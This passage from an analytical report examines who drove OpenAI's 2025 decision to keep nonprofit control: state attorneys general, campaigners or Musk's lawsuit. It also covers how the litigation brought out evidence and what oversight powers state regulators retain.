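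Jennings's office said OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI (2025) also credited "constructive dialogue" with the two offices when it announced the change. Both sides had a reason to give this account, since elected officials like to claim victories and OpenAI would rather defer to a regulator than to Musk. But the account fits the offices' powers, because either attorney general could have sued without relying on any promise to Musk.

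Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead with something like its original plan. Musk had already failed to get his injunction, and the campaigners had no power to block anything.

The timing is just as consistent with the campaigners having influenced OpenAI. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. Former employees offered their brief to the judge two days later, and a group of former employees, civic leaders and academics published an open letter to both attorneys general the same month. OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May and said it had listened to "civic leaders".

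OpenAI may not have meant its critics when it referred to civic leaders. It had appointed its own commission of civic leaders in April, and in the letter of 15 May its lawyers dismissed the petitioners' arguments, saying they "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". The lawyers also told Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. That was misleading, because OpenAI was planning to end that control when the petitioners wrote to him, as Jennings's office later confirmed.

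The same lawyers quoted the former employees' brief to show how valuable the nonprofit's control had been since 2019. Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept that brief, but OpenAI still conveyed its argument to the attorney general.

If the campaigners had kept quiet, the attorneys general would still have reviewed the deal. They might have concentrated on getting the nonprofit a fair price, as regulators often did when nonprofit health organizations became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The campaigners gave them public support for also insisting that the nonprofit keep control. The negotiations were private, so we can only guess how much difference this made.

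Musk's case could also have influenced OpenAI's change of plan, which came two months after Gonzalez Rogers offered him an early trial. A trial that fall would have threatened a deal that investors wanted done quickly. Fortune (2025) suggested in May that OpenAI was trying to shake off all its critics at once, including Musk. OpenAI's announcement does not mention him, but that proves little, because few companies would publicly credit a man they were suing for harassment.

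The main reason for doubt is that the new plan did little to address Musk's claims, and he continued the suit. The plan kept the for-profit business he objected to, removed the profit caps, and did not make OpenAI open source.

Musk's $97.4 billion bid may have influenced the plan more than his legal arguments did, by making it harder for the nonprofit to sell control cheaply. The nonprofit avoided that problem by keeping control. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that, with no change in control, the bid would have "no relevance" even if it had been genuine.

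Most likely, the attorneys general forced the change, and Musk and the campaigners made the original plan harder to defend. Without Musk, OpenAI would probably have ended up with a similar structure, perhaps a few months later. He deserves even less credit for the safety terms added between May and October, which were unlike anything he had asked the court to order.

### What a rich rival could supply

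Without Musk, the public would probably not have seen most of the disclosures. The attorneys general investigated for more than a year, but they mainly published the terms they had won, with little of the evidence behind them. California's agreement states that the attorney general was "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI had provided. Musk had the money and the standing to pursue OpenAI's records for years. His fame also helped fill the courtroom with reporters, so Florida's lawyers could quote Brockman's journal from the newspapers.

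Most of the evidence became public too late to affect the restructuring. The first extracts from the journal appeared in January 2026, and the trial testimony followed in April and May, months after the attorneys general had settled their terms. If McCauley's testimony had come first, the attorneys general might have demanded that somebody other than the chief executive report new models to the safety committee.

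Evidence from the lawsuit could still be useful to the state attorneys general. California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the company had left out no material facts, and the state's attorney general reserved all his rights. Proof that OpenAI had misdescribed its safety reviews might justify reopening the deal, but Brockman's hope in 2017 of making a billion dollars hardly would.

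If a donor without an AI company had sued, Bonta's office could not have refused to join on the ground that the plaintiff wanted OpenAI's assets for himself. The donor could have offered to settle in 2025 in return for outside safety tests without anyone suspecting that the tests were meant to slow a competitor. A donor who had never received Altman's summary of the for-profit's terms might also have had a better answer to the objection that the suit came too late, although OpenAI had announced the new company publicly in 2019. But no such donor sued, and few could have paid for a case this long.

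The attorneys general also had powers that Musk would not have gained by winning. Under California's agreement, the company's senior managers must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year.

Attorneys general in other states can investigate OpenAI's current conduct even if it never made them a promise. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed the company about its advertising, data handling and treatment of minors. Tom's Hardware took the breadth of their questions as a sign that they were also examining the safety risks of increasingly humanlike AI.
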